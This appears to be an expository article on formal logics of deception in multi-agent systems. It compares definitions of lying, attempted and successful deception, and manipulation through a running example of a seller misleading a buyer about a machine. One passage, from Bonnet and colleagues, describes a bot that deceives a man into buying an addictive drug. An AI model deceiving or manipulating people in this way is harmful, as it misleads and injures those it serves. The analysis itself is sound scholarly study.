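# Deception between agents as causing, or trying to cause, a false belief

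## What does it mean for one agent to deceive another?

In computer science and logic, an agent is anything that takes in information, forms beliefs and acts on them. *A Formal Account of Dishonesty* (Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2014) uses the term for human beings, robots and computer programs. A multi-agent system is a setting in which several agents act and affect one another, such as a market where programs buy and sell for their owners. Much of what an agent believes in such a setting comes from the other agents, so one agent can deceive another by giving it a false belief, which the second agent will then act on.

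Some early work on communication between programs assumed that agents would not deceive each other. Arcol, a language for messages between agents, required each agent to send only what it believed and allowed it to assume that every other agent did the same. Sakama and colleagues cite a warning that such a language is unsafe for electronic commerce or negotiation. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, makes a similar point about open systems, where agents can join and leave freely and cannot simply assume that others are trustworthy.

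In the example used throughout, agent *a* is selling a used machine to agent *b*. *a* believes that the machine is defective but tells *b* that it is sound. φ stands for the proposition "the machine is sound". *a* is the deceiver, the agent whose conduct is in question, and *b* is the target, the agent whose beliefs that conduct affects or is meant to affect. These terms name roles and apply whether or not *a* succeeds. A belief is whatever an agent takes to be true, rightly or wrongly.

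We can't tell from the story so far whether *a* deceived *b*, because it includes what *a* believed and said but not what *b* concluded from *a*'s statement.

### Lying and deceiving

*a* has certainly lied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition, on which a person lies by making a statement to someone else, believing it false and intending the other to believe it true. *a* meets these conditions by speaking, however *b* reacts. In the entry's example, Sophie tells Nicole that she got no homework today, and she has lied even though Nicole doesn't believe her.

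"Deceive", by contrast, is what philosophers call an achievement verb, a notion they trace to Gilbert Ryle. It applies only if the action succeeds. A doctor who treats a patient has cured him only if he gets better. Likewise, *a* can lie to *b* and even forge a service record, but *a* has deceived *b* only if *b* ends up with a false belief. The philosopher James Mahon, whom Sakama and colleagues quote, holds that without this effect on the other person, "no deceiving has occurred". Heidenreich gives an example similar to the sale, in which an estate agent lies about the quality of a parquet floor to a customer who is a skilled carpenter and can judge the wood for himself. The estate agent has lied to the carpenter but not deceived him, because the carpenter has no false belief about the floor.

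The estate agent engaged in attempted deception, which means acting to give the target a belief that the deceiver takes to be false, whether or not it works. Sakama and colleagues count an attempt as deception only if it succeeds, which fits ordinary usage well. But usage is a fairly weak guide to what researchers should define or measure, and an agent that lies all day to sceptical buyers may be worth worrying about whether we say it deceives them or only tries to.

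A lie can also partly succeed. *Lying, Liars and Language* (Simpson 1992) distinguishes three degrees of success, which also apply to the sale. *b* may come to believe that the machine is sound, at least partly because of what *a* said. Or *b* may think *a* is sincere but mistaken, and go on believing that the machine is defective. Or *b* may see that *a* is asking for trust and refuse it, in which case *a* has still lied but has convinced *b* of nothing. In the second case, *b* has no false belief about the machine but does have one about *a*, namely that *a* believes what *a* said. So a claim that *a* deceived *b* is incomplete unless it includes what the deception was about.

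Deceiving, unlike lying, doesn't require a statement. Someone can deceive by packing a bag as if for a holiday in order to catch a thief, or by wearing a wedding ring while unmarried (both examples are from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on lying). *a* could paint over a crack in the casing and say nothing. A true statement can also deceive. In another example from the entry, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is true, but she went out with him the night before. Philosophers call this a palter. The seller would palter by saying "it passed inspection in March" about a machine that broke down in April. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, whose 1977 article still shapes the discussion, also count merely letting someone's false belief stand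 as deception.

### False belief in a model with two worlds

To describe such cases precisely, logicians need a way to represent false beliefs. Jaakko Hintikka set out the standard one in 1962. An agent with incomplete information allows for several ways the world might be, which logicians call possible worlds. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) explains that the agent believes a proposition if the proposition is true in every world the agent considers possible.

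Two worlds are enough for the sale. In w₁ the machine is sound, and in w₂ it is defective. Suppose that the machine really is defective, so that w₂ is the actual world. The model then needs a set of arrows for each agent, where an arrow from one world to another means that in the first world the agent considers the second possible. (Structures of this kind are called Kripke models.)

Before *a* speaks, *b* has no idea about the machine. *b*'s arrows from w₂ lead to w₁, where φ is true, and to w₂ itself, where φ is false, so *b* believes neither φ nor its negation. *b* trusts *a*, so after *a* speaks, *b*'s arrows from either world lead only to w₁. φ is now true in every world that *b* considers possible, so *b* believes it, even though it is false in w₂, the actual world.

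Write B_b φ for "*b* believes φ", ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and". *b*'s false belief is then

¬φ ∧ B_b φ

or in words: the machine is not sound, and *b* believes that it is. The position of the "not" matters. B_b ¬φ means that *b* believes the machine is not sound. ¬B_b φ means only that *b* does not believe it is sound, which is also true of a buyer who hasn't made up her mind.

The same model can also represent the seller's beliefs. If *a*'s arrows lead from each world only to itself, *a*'s belief about the machine is right in both worlds. At w₂, *a* therefore believes that the machine is defective (B_a ¬φ). The model also represents beliefs about beliefs. At w₂, the only world *b* considers possible is w₁, where *a* believes that the machine is sound, so *b* believes that *a* is sincere. The only world *a* considers possible is w₂, where *b* believes φ, so *a* believes that the lie has worked.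 Two worlds and four arrows can thus represent much of a successful lie, but they don't show that *a*'s words redirected *b*'s arrows.

Simpson's middle outcome, where *b* thinks *a* is sincere but mistaken, requires a third world. In w₃ the machine is defective, as in w₂, but *a* believes that it is sound. If *b*'s arrow from w₂ leads to w₃ alone, *b* correctly believes that the machine is defective but wrongly believes that *a* thinks it is sound. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues use an example about a late arrival for a job interview to show that two worlds can have all the same plain facts and still differ in what their agents believe or know.

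### Why knowledge will not do

Logicians also have an operator for knowledge, K, but it cannot replace B here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives as uncontroversial the principle that if someone knows a proposition, the proposition is true. In symbols, this is K_b φ → φ, where the arrow means "if … then". Writing *b*'s false belief as ¬φ ∧ K_b φ would therefore produce a contradiction, because K_b φ implies φ.

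The arrows give the same result. For knowledge, every world must have an arrow to itself, since an agent's information can't rule out the way things actually are. If we add that arrow to *b*'s side of the model at w₂, *b* again considers a world with a defective machine possible, and so no longer knows that the machine is sound. In the models that *Reasoning Under the Principle of Maximum Entropy for Modal Logics* (2013) describes, the real world must be among the worlds an agent considers possible for knowledge, but may lie outside them for belief. A deceiver needs it to lie outside them, because otherwise everything the other agent believes would be true. *Comprehensive Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning* (2021), on programs that plan around what other agents know or believe, makes the same distinction between knowledge and belief.

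Van Ditmarsch and colleagues give an example in which Ann has e-mailed Bob about a dinner on Sunday, and Bob's roommate Charlie might like to be sure that Bob thinks there is no dinner. They first write Charlie's goal with a K (knowledge) for Bob, then remark that a B (belief) would be more reasonable. The goal requires B because there is a dinner, so Bob can't know that there isn't one.

The usual system for belief, KD45, does not require beliefs to be true, but it has other principles, whose labels make up its name. Under K, *b* believes the consequences of *b*'s beliefs. If *b* believes that the machine is sound and that a sound machine will last ten years, then *b* believes that this one will last ten years. Under D, *b*'s beliefs are consistent, so *b* never believes both φ and ¬φ. Principles 4 and 5 concern introspection. Under 4, if *b* believes something, *b* believes that *b* believes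 it. Under 5, if *b* does not believe something, *b* believes that *b* does not believe it.

An agent that obeys axiom K believes every logical consequence of its beliefs. This idealisation is called logical omniscience, and Sakama and colleagues accept it as a limitation of their system. It matters for deception because a seller can hide a machine's defect in a manual by spreading the information across three tables that nobody would think to combine. A real buyer may believe every line of the manual and still think the machine is sound, whereas an ideal buyer in KD45 would have inferred the defect.

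D and 5 imply that *b* can never believe ¬φ ∧ B_b φ, that is, that *b*'s own belief in φ is false. Suppose *b* did believe this. Then *b* would believe ¬φ, so by consistency *b* would not believe φ, and by introspection *b* would believe that *b* does not believe φ. But *b* would also believe that *b* does believe φ, and consistency rules out holding both beliefs. (Philosophers call sentences of this kind Moore sentences, after G. E. Moore, who noticed how odd it is to assert "p, but I do not believe p".) *b* can find out tomorrow that *a*'s story was false today, but *b* will never answer yes if asked now whether *b* is wrong about the machine. Anyone who wants to show that *b* has a false belief therefore has to learn what *b* believes and check the machine separately.

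### Six ways the sale can go

The example has several cases, and in each one *a* tells *b* that the machine is sound. In the first four, the machine is defective and *a* believes that it is.

| Outcome | What happens | The machine and *b*'s belief | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| *b* falls for it | *b* trusts *a* and comes to believe that the machine is sound | ¬φ ∧ B_b φ | Does the result make this deception, or what *a* was trying to do? |
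| *b* doubts *a* | *b* does not accept the claim | ¬φ ∧ ¬B_b φ | Is a lie that convinces nobody a case of deception? |
| *b* already believed φ | *b* thought the machine sound beforehand and still does | ¬φ ∧ B_b φ | Can *a* deceive *b* without changing *b*'s mind? |
| *b* believes φ because of someone else | *b* ignores *a* and relies on a friend's word | ¬φ ∧ B_b φ | Must the belief rest on something that *a* said, showed or did? |
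| *a* is wrong | *a* believes the machine defective, but it is sound; *b* believes *a* | φ ∧ B_b φ | Must the belief be false in fact, or only in *a*'s eyes? |
| *a* misleads *b* by accident | *a* has no wish to mislead, and *b* ends up with a false belief anyway | ¬φ ∧ B_b φ | Can there be deception without an aim to deceive? |

The third case covers two situations. In one, *b* was about to call a mechanic and would have lost the false belief, but *a*'s assurance stopped *b* from calling. In the other, *b* would have kept the belief whatever *a* said. The table does not distinguish the two situations, but a definition may have to.

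Heidenreich's example for the fourth is again an estate agent, this time a novice who dresses like an expert to mislead a customer. The customer does come to believe he is an expert, but only because a friend said so, not because of the outfit.

The fifth has a literary precedent in Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on lying retells. Pablo Ibbieta, a prisoner in the Spanish Civil War, wants to protect his comrade Ramon Gris, so he tells his interrogators that Gris is hiding in the cemetery, which he believes is false. Gris is in fact there, so Ibbieta's attempt to give them a false belief gives them a true one, and the guards arrest Gris.

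The sixth case can arise from ambiguity or error, and the same entry gives an example of each. Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. On another occasion, she mistakenly believes that there is no philosophy talk on Friday and tells Paul so. Philosophers disagree over whether Steffi deceives Paul or merely misleads him.

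Four of the six rows have the same formula. In each, the machine is defective and *b* believes it is sound, but the rows differ in how *b* came to believe this and what *a* was doing. The belief operator cannot express either difference, so logicians add operators for action, E for bringing something about and H for attempting to.

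## How can causing a belief, or trying to, be written in logic?

Like B, the action operators take an agent and a proposition. E_a ψ reads "*a* brings it about that ψ". It comes from the philosopher Ingmar Pörn's logic of action, and Heidenreich explains it as meaning that *a* is the decisive factor in ψ's coming true. H_a ψ reads "*a* attempts to bring it about that ψ". Santos and colleagues introduced it for actions that may or may not work. One principle holds for E but not for H:

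E_a ψ → ψ

If *a* brings about ψ, then ψ is true, but ψ may be false if *a* only tries to bring it about. When ψ is B_b φ, E_a B_b φ means that *a* brings it about that *b* believes the machine is sound. This implies B_b φ, so E_a B_b φ ∧ ¬B_b φ is a contradiction. H_a B_b φ means only that *a* tries to bring about this belief, so H_a B_b φ ∧ ¬B_b φ is consistent and describes a failed attempt.

The converse of the principle doesn't hold. If *b* ignores *a* but believes a friend who says that φ, then B_b φ is true but E_a B_b φ is false, because the friend caused the belief. So E can express who caused a false belief, which ¬φ ∧ B_b φ cannot. It also matters whether E_a applies to φ or to B_b φ. A seller who repairs the machine makes E_a φ true, while a seller who lies about it makes at most E_a B_b φ true.

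Neither operator specifies what *a* did or why. Heidenreich takes both to leave out intention. This is clearly right for E, since people often bring things about by accident. It is harder to accept for H, because someone who tries to convince a buyer surely intends to.

### Four definitions from the study of fraud

Babak Sadighi Firozabadi, Yao-Hua Tan and Ronald Lee (1999) needed a definition of deception for their work on fraud in trade procedures. As Sakama and colleagues summarise their account, an agent commits fraud when it violates an obligation and deceives another agent into thinking that it has fulfilled it. Bons, Dignum and colleagues (2000), in *A Formal Analysis of Auditing Principles for Electronic Trade Procedures*, explain that new trading partners have no prior reason to trust each other, so they exchange documents to verify that each has done its part. Forged documents undermine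 this verification, which the partners rely on in place of trust.

Firozabadi, Tan and Lee give four formulas, which combine two conditions on the deceiver's belief with the two action operators.

| | *a* brings the belief about | *a* attempts to |
|---|---|---|
| *a* does not believe φ | ¬B_a φ ∧ E_a B_b φ | ¬B_a φ ∧ H_a B_b φ |
| *a* believes φ is false | B_a ¬φ ∧ E_a B_b φ | B_a ¬φ ∧ H_a B_b φ |

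An agent in KD45 has consistent beliefs, so B_a ¬φ implies ¬B_a φ, and any case that satisfies a formula in the bottom row also satisfies the one above it. The top row also covers a seller who has never looked at the machine and says it is sound anyway. Sakama and colleagues follow the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in calling this bullshit rather than lying.

If the seller believes the machine is defective, only the choice between E and H affects the results. They are as follows for the six outcomes of the sale.

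| Outcome | B_a ¬φ ∧ E_a B_b φ | B_a ¬φ ∧ H_a B_b φ |
|---|---|---|
| *b* falls for it | true | true |
| *b* doubts *a* | false | true |
| *b* already believed φ | depends on whether E covers keeping a belief in place | true |
| *b* believes φ because of someone else | false | true |
| *a* is wrong about the machine | true | true |
| *a* misleads *b* by accident | true | false |

When *b* already believed φ, whether another agent brought that belief about depends on how we read E. In an earlier paper that distinguishes eight forms of deception, Sakama and Caminada reserve E for changes and use a separate operator for letting things stay as they are. On that reading, a seller whose assurance stops *b* from calling a mechanic has not brought about *b*'s belief, though on a looser reading of "decisive factor" the seller has.

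The accident in the last row could happen if *a* knows the machine is defective but repaints it green simply because *a* likes green, and *b* takes the fresh paint as a sign of good condition. This satisfies the E version because *a* believes φ is false and has caused *b* to believe φ, even though *a* was not trying to convince anyone. If *a* makes an honest mistake, sincerely thinking the machine is sound and saying so, none of the four formulas is true, because *a* believes φ.

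None of the four formulas contains ¬φ, so all of them are true even if the seller *a* wrongly believes the machine is broken and lies that it works. By these formulas, *a* deceives *b* even though the belief *b* forms is true.

Sakama and colleagues report that Firozabadi, Tan and Lee regarded an agent who tries to deceive and fails as still a deceptive agent, which is a reason to keep the H versions. This makes sense for their purpose. If a bank clerk spots a forged certificate, the forger has deceived nobody, but whoever designs the procedure will want a way to describe what the forger did, if only because the next clerk may be less alert. However, Heidenreich traces their work to a definition of fraud by M. Simmons, on which the victim believes the lie, acts on it and loses money or property. The forger has not committed fraud by that definition, so the H versions are much wider than the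 notion they were meant to serve.

### An intention and a belief, but no act

Barry O'Neill's definition of 2003 includes the intention that those formulas lack. With I_a ψ for "*a* intends that ψ", it is

I_a B_b φ ∧ B_a ¬φ ∧ B_b φ

This means that *a* intends *b* to believe that the machine is sound, *a* believes that it is not, and *b* believes that it is. A buyer who doubts *a* has not been deceived, because B_b φ is false. The green paint is not deception either, because *a* intended nothing by it.

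But O'Neill's formula contains no act by *a*. Sakama and colleagues object that it can be true whatever *a* does, which they call "rather odd". Suppose *a* is about to tell *b* that a machine is sound when a friend phones *b* and says the same thing, and *b* believes the friend. *a* intends *b* to believe that the machine is sound, *a* disbelieves it, and *b* believes it, so by O'Neill's definition *a* has deceived *b* without saying anything.

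Replacing B_b φ with E_a B_b φ would exclude the phone call, since the friend, not *a*, brought about the belief. The new formula still wouldn't specify what *a* did to convince *b*.

### Putting the evidence into the formula

Heidenreich, drawing on several philosophers, calls this missing element the evidence condition. The deceiver must supply something from which the target draws the false conclusion, such as a statement, a document, or a suit that makes a novice look like an expert.

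Jones and Firozabadi (2001), in *On the Characterisation of a Trusting Agent*, give a definition with evidence in it. As Heidenreich reports the formula, it needs three more symbols. m stands for the evidence, for instance that *b* has an inspection certificate. Oφ means that it ought to be the case that φ. X ⇒ₛ Y means that X counts as Y within an institution s, in the way that getting a plastic card with your name on it counts as being a student if a university issues the card. The formula is

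¬B_a φ ∧ E_a B_b E_a m ∧ (((E_a m ⇒ₛ Oφ) ∧ B_b E_a m) → B_b φ)

So *a* does not believe the machine is sound, and *a* brings it about that *b* believes *a* has supplied a certificate. The final part is a conditional: if supplying a certificate counts in this trade as meaning that the machine ought to be sound, and *b* believes *a* has supplied one, then *b* believes the machine is sound.

This formula does not entail B_b φ, although Heidenreich holds that it includes success. Applying E_a ψ → ψ to the middle part gives B_b E_a m, which is half of the conditional's "if" part. The formula does not assert the other half, E_a m ⇒ₛ Oφ. Suppose *a* printed the certificate at home and no institution recognises it. *b* believes that *a* supplied it, *a* does not believe that the machine is sound, and the conditional is true because its "if" part is false. Every part of the definition holds, yet *b*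 may still not believe that the machine is sound. To entail B_b φ, the definition has to state separately that the certificate counts as a guarantee, which Heidenreich in effect assumes in the paraphrase.

With that addition the definition works. It also covers cases where E_a m is false, because *b* only has to believe that *a* supplied a certificate. For example, *a* could tell *b* that the certificate is in the post.

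Georg Meggle's definition of successful deception (2000), which Heidenreich also reports, uses C_ab m for "*a* communicates m to *b*":

I_a B_b φ ∧ B_a ¬φ ∧ C_ab m ∧ B_a(C_ab m → B_b φ) ∧ (C_ab m → B_b φ)

This does entail B_b φ, because *a* communicates m, and if *a* communicates m then *b* believes φ. Heidenreich explains the last part, C_ab m → B_b φ, as meaning that the evidence causes *b*'s belief, but the ordinary "if … then" of logic is true whenever its second half is true, for whatever reason. Suppose *a* sends the certificate, *b* throws it away unread, and *b* believes φ on the friend's word. Then C_ab m → B_b φ is true because B_b φ is true, even though the certificate didn't cause the belief.

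*a*'s belief about the evidence doesn't help much. If *a* believes that it has communicated m, as communicating agents always do in Sakama and colleagues' logic, then believing C_ab m → B_b φ amounts to believing B_b φ. With an ordinary arrow, Meggle's definition therefore adds only a message and *a*'s confidence that *b* believes φ to O'Neill's. By that definition, a confident seller has deceived *b* even if the seller's certificate went straight into the bin. An arrow that meant "causes" would avoid this.

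Sakama and colleagues report another formula by Firozabadi and Jones, ¬B_a φ ∧ E_a(Δ, B_b φ), where Δ means that a document or piece of information reaches *b*. The formula means that *a* does not believe φ and gets *b* to believe φ by bringing Δ about. Firozabadi and Jones offered this as a definition of lying, which Sakama and colleagues reject, partly because a lie need not succeed. It works rather better as a definition of deceiving someone with a document, since one operator covers both the effect and the means. The case of the binned certificate does not fit this definition, because *b* did not come to believe φ through the certificate.

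### A lie that causes the belief

Sakama and colleagues separate the lie from its effect. In their notation, the traditional definition of lying becomes

LIE_ab(φ) = C_ab φ ∧ B_a ¬φ ∧ I_a B_b φ

with one part each for the statement, the disbelief and the intention. One of their theorems is that LIE_ab(φ) implies B_a LIE_ab(φ), so in this logic a liar always believes that it is lying. We shouldn't expect the same theorem for deception, because *a* would then always have to be right about whether *b* was convinced.

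A variant covers liars who cannot hope that anyone will believe what they say. Suppose a crime boss has found out that one of his men is an undercover FBI agent, who doesn't know that his cover is blown. The boss tells him that there are no informants in the organisation. He can't intend the agent to believe this, since the agent is himself the informant. He intends the agent to believe that the boss believes it, so the variant replaces I_a B_b φ with I_a B_b B_a φ. A seller who lies in this way succeeds if the buyer thinks the seller is sincere but mistaken.

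Often a liar wants the target to draw a further conclusion, and Sakama and colleagues also define this case. In the sale, let ψ be "this machine is worth the asking price". Under their definition, *a* tells *b* φ while believing φ false, intends *b* to believe ψ, does not think *b* believes ψ yet, and thinks *b* believes that ψ follows from φ. *a* can be wrong about how *b* reasons. *b* may believe φ, that the machine is sound, but not ψ, because the price still seems too high.

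For deception itself, they need a connective that is stronger than "if … then". They write p ⇒ q for "q is a consequence of p" (unlike ⇒ₛ, this arrow has nothing to do with institutions), with the axiom

(p ⇒ q) → (p ∧ q)

So where q is a consequence of p, both p and q are true. Deception by lying is then

LIE_ab(φ) ⇒ B_b φ

By the axiom, this implies that *a* lied and that *b* believes φ. The lie already includes the intention and the disbelief, so this implies all three parts of O'Neill's definition, but the converse does not hold.

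The axiom also works in one direction only. From LIE_ab(φ) and B_b φ we can't infer LIE_ab(φ) ⇒ B_b φ. So this combination is open to us:

LIE_ab(φ) ∧ B_b φ ∧ ¬(LIE_ab(φ) ⇒ B_b φ)

*a* can lie to *b*, and *b* can believe the lie's content, without the lie having deceived *b*. The meaning of ⇒ in terms of worlds shows how this is possible. Each world has a set of worlds selected from it, and p ⇒ q is true at a world if q is true in every selected world where p is true. Suppose that in one world *a* lies, *b* distrusts *a*, and the friend's call convinces *b*. Suppose also that the worlds selected from it include one where *a* tells the same lie but the friend never calls, so *b* does not believe φ. Then LIE_ab(φ) ⇒ B_b φ is false in the first world, even though *a* lies there and *b* believes φ.

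This depends on which worlds we select. If we selected only the world where the friend calls, the connective would be true and *a* would have deceived *b*. Sakama and colleagues describe deception only informally and refer to earlier papers for the connective's properties, so the formula gives the right answer about the friend only if someone supplies a sensible rule for selecting worlds. The formula's limitation is that it has a place for the causal link but relies on that rule to fill it.

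The definition does not include what *b* believed beforehand, so the same formula covers a buyer who already believed φ. Sakama and colleagues explain that the lie may contribute to *b* either acquiring the belief or continuing to hold it. By this definition, a seller whose assurance kept *b* from calling a mechanic has deceived *b*, but a seller whose words made no difference has not.

Sakama and colleagues use the same pattern for other kinds of dishonesty. They replace the lie with intentional bullshit, a half-truth or the withholding of information, each paired with the belief it produces. The pattern can therefore also represent a seller who misleads *b* with a true remark about the March inspection, or who says nothing about the defect.

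Sakama and colleagues introduce deception as causing someone to have a false belief, but their definition does not include ¬φ, and neither LIE_ab(φ) nor B_b φ requires φ to be false. Suppose *a* tells *b* that a machine is sound while believing it is not, and *b* believes *a*. If the machine turns out to be sound, the formula is true even though *b* has no false belief about the machine. The definitions of O'Neill, Meggle, and Jones and Firozabadi have the same gap. Adding ¬φ would close it in every case, but whether *a* is a deceiver would then depend on the state of the machine.

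E and ⇒ also differ in that E_a B_b φ attributes *b*'s belief to the agent, whereas LIE_ab(φ) ⇒ B_b φ attributes it to a particular act. Suppose that *b* doesn't believe what *a* says, but *a* then convinces *b* with a forged service record. Then *a* has brought about the belief, but not by the spoken lie.

### Must a definition of deception include success?

In his 2016 review, Heidenreich compares the logical definitions with criteria taken from philosophers. The deceiver must believe φ false, or at least not believe it true. There must also be a target, an intention to deceive, evidence and success, and the definition must not require a statement. None of the modal definitions of deception he reviews meets all these criteria. The E versions from Firozabadi, Tan and Lee lack intention and evidence. Jones and Firozabadi's definition lacks only intention, and Meggle's fails only because it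 requires communication.

Heidenreich calls those two, together with Sakama and Caminada's eight forms, the most suitable because each lacks only one condition. But by his own account O'Neill's definition also lacks only one, evidence, so the number of missing conditions can't explain why he ranks the others higher. Evidence may deserve more weight than intention, which he describes as disputed, but the eight forms lack evidence too.

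Heidenreich rejects the H versions outright because they don't require the attempt to succeed. That fits the verb "deceive", but it is a weak argument against Firozabadi, Tan and Lee, who had considered the agent who fails and decided to call it deceptive. Heidenreich assumes the opposite and gives no reason why people who study fraud should adopt his criterion.

The formula B_a ¬φ ∧ H_a B_b φ describes Heidenreich's estate agent, who failed to convince the carpenter. A logic with both E and H can express both successful and attempted deception. Using one word for both risks confusing the two formulas.

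### Side effects and concealment

E covers anything that *a* brings about, including things *a* never had in mind. *A Deliberate BIAT Logic for Modeling Manipulations* (Leturc and Bonnet, 2020) keeps E for all effects of an agent's actions and adds Eᵈ for deliberate ones. ("BIAT" is short for "bringing it about that".) In the paper's example, a driver deliberately crashes a car for the insurance money and someone dies in the accident. The driver brought about both the crash and the death, but only the crash deliberately. In the sale, a third person, *c*, might overhear *a*'s lie to *b* and believe it. Then E_a B_c φ is true and Eᵈ_a B_c φ is false, so *a* deceived *c* unintentionally.

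Leturc and Bonnet's axioms include Eᵈ_a ψ → E_a ψ (if a deliberately brings about ψ, then a brings about ψ) and E_a ψ → ψ (if a brings about ψ, then ψ is true). So Eᵈ_a B_b φ implies B_b φ, meaning that if a deliberately causes b to believe φ, then b believes φ.

They use Eᵈ to define what they call a credible lie. Leaving aside a clause for whatever else *a* may be doing deliberately at the same time, the definition is

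B_a ¬φ ∧ Eᵈ_a(B_b φ ∧ ¬K_b B_a ¬φ)

Agent *a* believes that the machine is defective, and deliberately causes *b* to believe that it is sound and keeps *b* from knowing what *a* believes. None of the earlier definitions required *a* to hide anything from *b*, although most lies would fail if the target knew what the liar believed.

Leturc and Bonnet also assume that agents know their own deliberate effects: Eᵈ_a ψ → K_a Eᵈ_a ψ. Since a deliberate effect has to be real, Eᵈ_a B_b φ implies K_a B_b φ, so a deliberate deceiver always knows that the deception has worked. A companion axiom states that if *a* does not deliberately bring something about, *a* knows that it doesn't. So when *b* nods politely without believing *a*, *a* knows that it has not deliberately convinced *b*. Real sellers often wrongly think they have convinced a buyer who only nodded. The axioms rule out this mistake, and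 the logic has no counterpart to H that could describe these sellers.

Their main subject is manipulation, which concerns what *b* does as well as what *b* believes. *a* manipulates *b* by deliberately getting *b* to do something while making sure that *b* does not know *a* is doing so. They illustrate this with a seller on a shopping website who tells a customer "You can trust me" and adds that the customer is free to check. In one possible world, the seller is building trust to make the sale. In another, the customer has the same trust and buys the product, but the seller has no such scheme. The customer can't tell these two worlds apart, and so does not know about the scheme in the world where there is one. The definition does not depend on the product's quality, so a seller can manipulate a customer into buying a good product.

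In a third world in the example, the customer buys without trusting the seller and knows exactly what the seller is trying to do. Leturc and Bonnet derive that the seller has coerced the customer. They describe coercion as influence by pressure, like a robber's with a gun, but their formula doesn't include pressure. It requires only that *a* deliberately get *b* to act deliberately and make sure that *b* knows it. Much ordinary salesmanship meets these conditions.

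### From a changed belief to a changed choice

*Influencing Choices by Changing Beliefs* (Bonnet, Leturc and colleagues, 2021) adds time and alternatives. It uses an action operator from the STIT ("seeing to it that") family of logics. Agent *a* sees to a result if *a*'s choice guarantees it whatever the other agents do at that moment, and the result was not inevitable. *a* persuades *b* of φ if *a* knowingly sees to it that *b* believes φ at the next moment. *a* deceives *b* if *a* persuades *b* of φ while believing that φ will be false then.

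The authors state that this captures only successful deception. By this definition, *a* has not deceived *b* in either of two cases involving the friend. In the first, the friend may or may not call and *b* will believe only the friend, so *a*'s words don't guarantee *b*'s belief. In the second, the friend has already called and *b*'s mind is made up, so *b*'s belief is inevitable. A seller who keeps *b* from losing a belief can still count as deceiving *b*, since persuasion includes maintaining a belief *b* already has.

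However, requiring a guaranteed result is a strict condition. Suppose the friend could ring at the crucial moment and warn *b*, but happens not to, and *b* believes *a*. By this definition *a* did not deceive *b*, because *a*'s choice did not guarantee *b*'s belief, but most people would say that *a* deceived *b* and was lucky. Sakama and colleagues' connective avoids this consequence if the friend gives no warning in the selected worlds.

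In return, Bonnet and colleagues can derive what *b* will do. They call an agent optimistically rational if it chooses an action whose best outcome, according to its beliefs, is at least as good as the best outcome of any alternative. They prove that if *a* persuades *b* that a certain action may turn out well and that no other will, and knows that *b* can take that action and will be optimistically rational, then *a* influences *b* to take it. Their example is a bot that persuades a man with back pain to buy an addictive drug by promising that it is safe. The bot knows that addiction would be bad for him, so they call this malevolent deception. They call deception benevolent if the deceiver believes that the false belief will do the target good, and reckless if the deceiver doesn't know whether it will do good or harm.

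An agent can also change another's choice without persuading them of anything. When the man's wife finds out about the pills, she hides them, and he stops taking them because he no longer can.

The theorem needs a different premise if *b* is pessimistic, meaning that *b* compares actions by their worst possible outcomes. In that case, *a* has to persuade *b* that buying has no bad outcome and that every alternative has one. Telling *b* that the machine is sound addresses only the first point. To persuade *b* of the second, *a* would have to say something else, perhaps that the price goes up tomorrow.

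## When does an attempt count as successful deception?

A lie can affect *b*'s beliefs without deceiving *b*. *b* might end up with a true belief or no belief about the machine, or might get the false belief from somebody else. Philosophers have tested definitions of deception on such cases, often adding a clause to a definition for each case it got wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the traditional definition of deceiving someone as intentionally causing them to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. The dictionary definition it quotes, "to cause to believe what is false", is too broad, because a white object that looks red in a certain light also causes a false belief.

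### Must the belief be false?

The traditional definition requires that *b*'s belief is false and that *a* thinks it is false. Of these two conditions, the formula B_a ¬φ ∧ E_a B_b φ includes only the second.

The formula does not entail ¬φ, because a model with three worlds can make both the formula and φ true. In u₁, the actual world, the machine is sound but *a* believes that it is defective. In u₂ it is defective and *a* believes so, and in u₃ it is sound and *a* believes so. *a*'s arrow from u₁ leads to u₂, while *a*'s arrows from u₂ and u₃ each lead back to the world they start from. After *a* has lied, all of *b*'s arrows lead to u₃. At u₁, *a* therefore believes that the machine is defective and *b* believes that it is sound. If *a*'s words were the decisive factor, E_a B_b φ is also true. The whole formula is then true at u₁, where the machine is sound.

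In this model, *b* is right about the machine but still wrong about *a*, because the only world *b* considers possible is u₃, where *a* believes that the machine is sound. If the guards of Sartre's prisoner took him at his word, they were likewise wrong about what he believed. According to the Stanford entry, he lied to them but did not deceive them about where Gris was, which leaves open that he deceived them about his own belief.

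It seems better to keep ¬φ in the success condition and let the attempt depend on what the seller believes. One objection is that requiring falsity makes deception a matter of luck. Suppose two sellers tell the same lie with the same beliefs, and a mechanic later discovers that one of the machines was fine all along. It seems odd to call only one of the sellers a deceiver. But we can still say that both attempted to deceive, which covers what they have in common. Only one succeeded, because the other's buyer has no false belief about the machine.

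Hans van Ditmarsch and three co-authors avoid the problem in *On the Logic of Lying* (2012). They treat the speaker as the observer of the whole system, whose beliefs the listeners take to be the truth. A lie then requires that p is false, rather than that the speaker believes p is false. This simplifies their logic for studying how information changes, but the logic cannot represent a mistaken deceiver.

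A deceiver may also have no opinion about φ. In a case from Bas van Fraassen, Michael has no belief about whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous. In a case from Annette Barnes, Alyce puts a fake rabbit in Evelyn's garden, where a shy real one also lives. Evelyn phones to say that she is looking at a rabbit. She is looking at the fake, but Alyce can't tell which one Evelyn sees, so she doesn't believe that Evelyn is wrong.

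Thomas Carson's definition covers both cases because it requires that the belief be false and that the deceiver not believe it true. In the Stanford entry, James Mahon does not find the cases compelling. If they are deception, though, the definition must include ¬φ, the condition that the proposition is false. Neither Michael nor Alyce believes that the proposition is false, so whether this condition is met depends only on the facts about the bridge and the rabbit.

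### Beliefs that begin, persist or disappear

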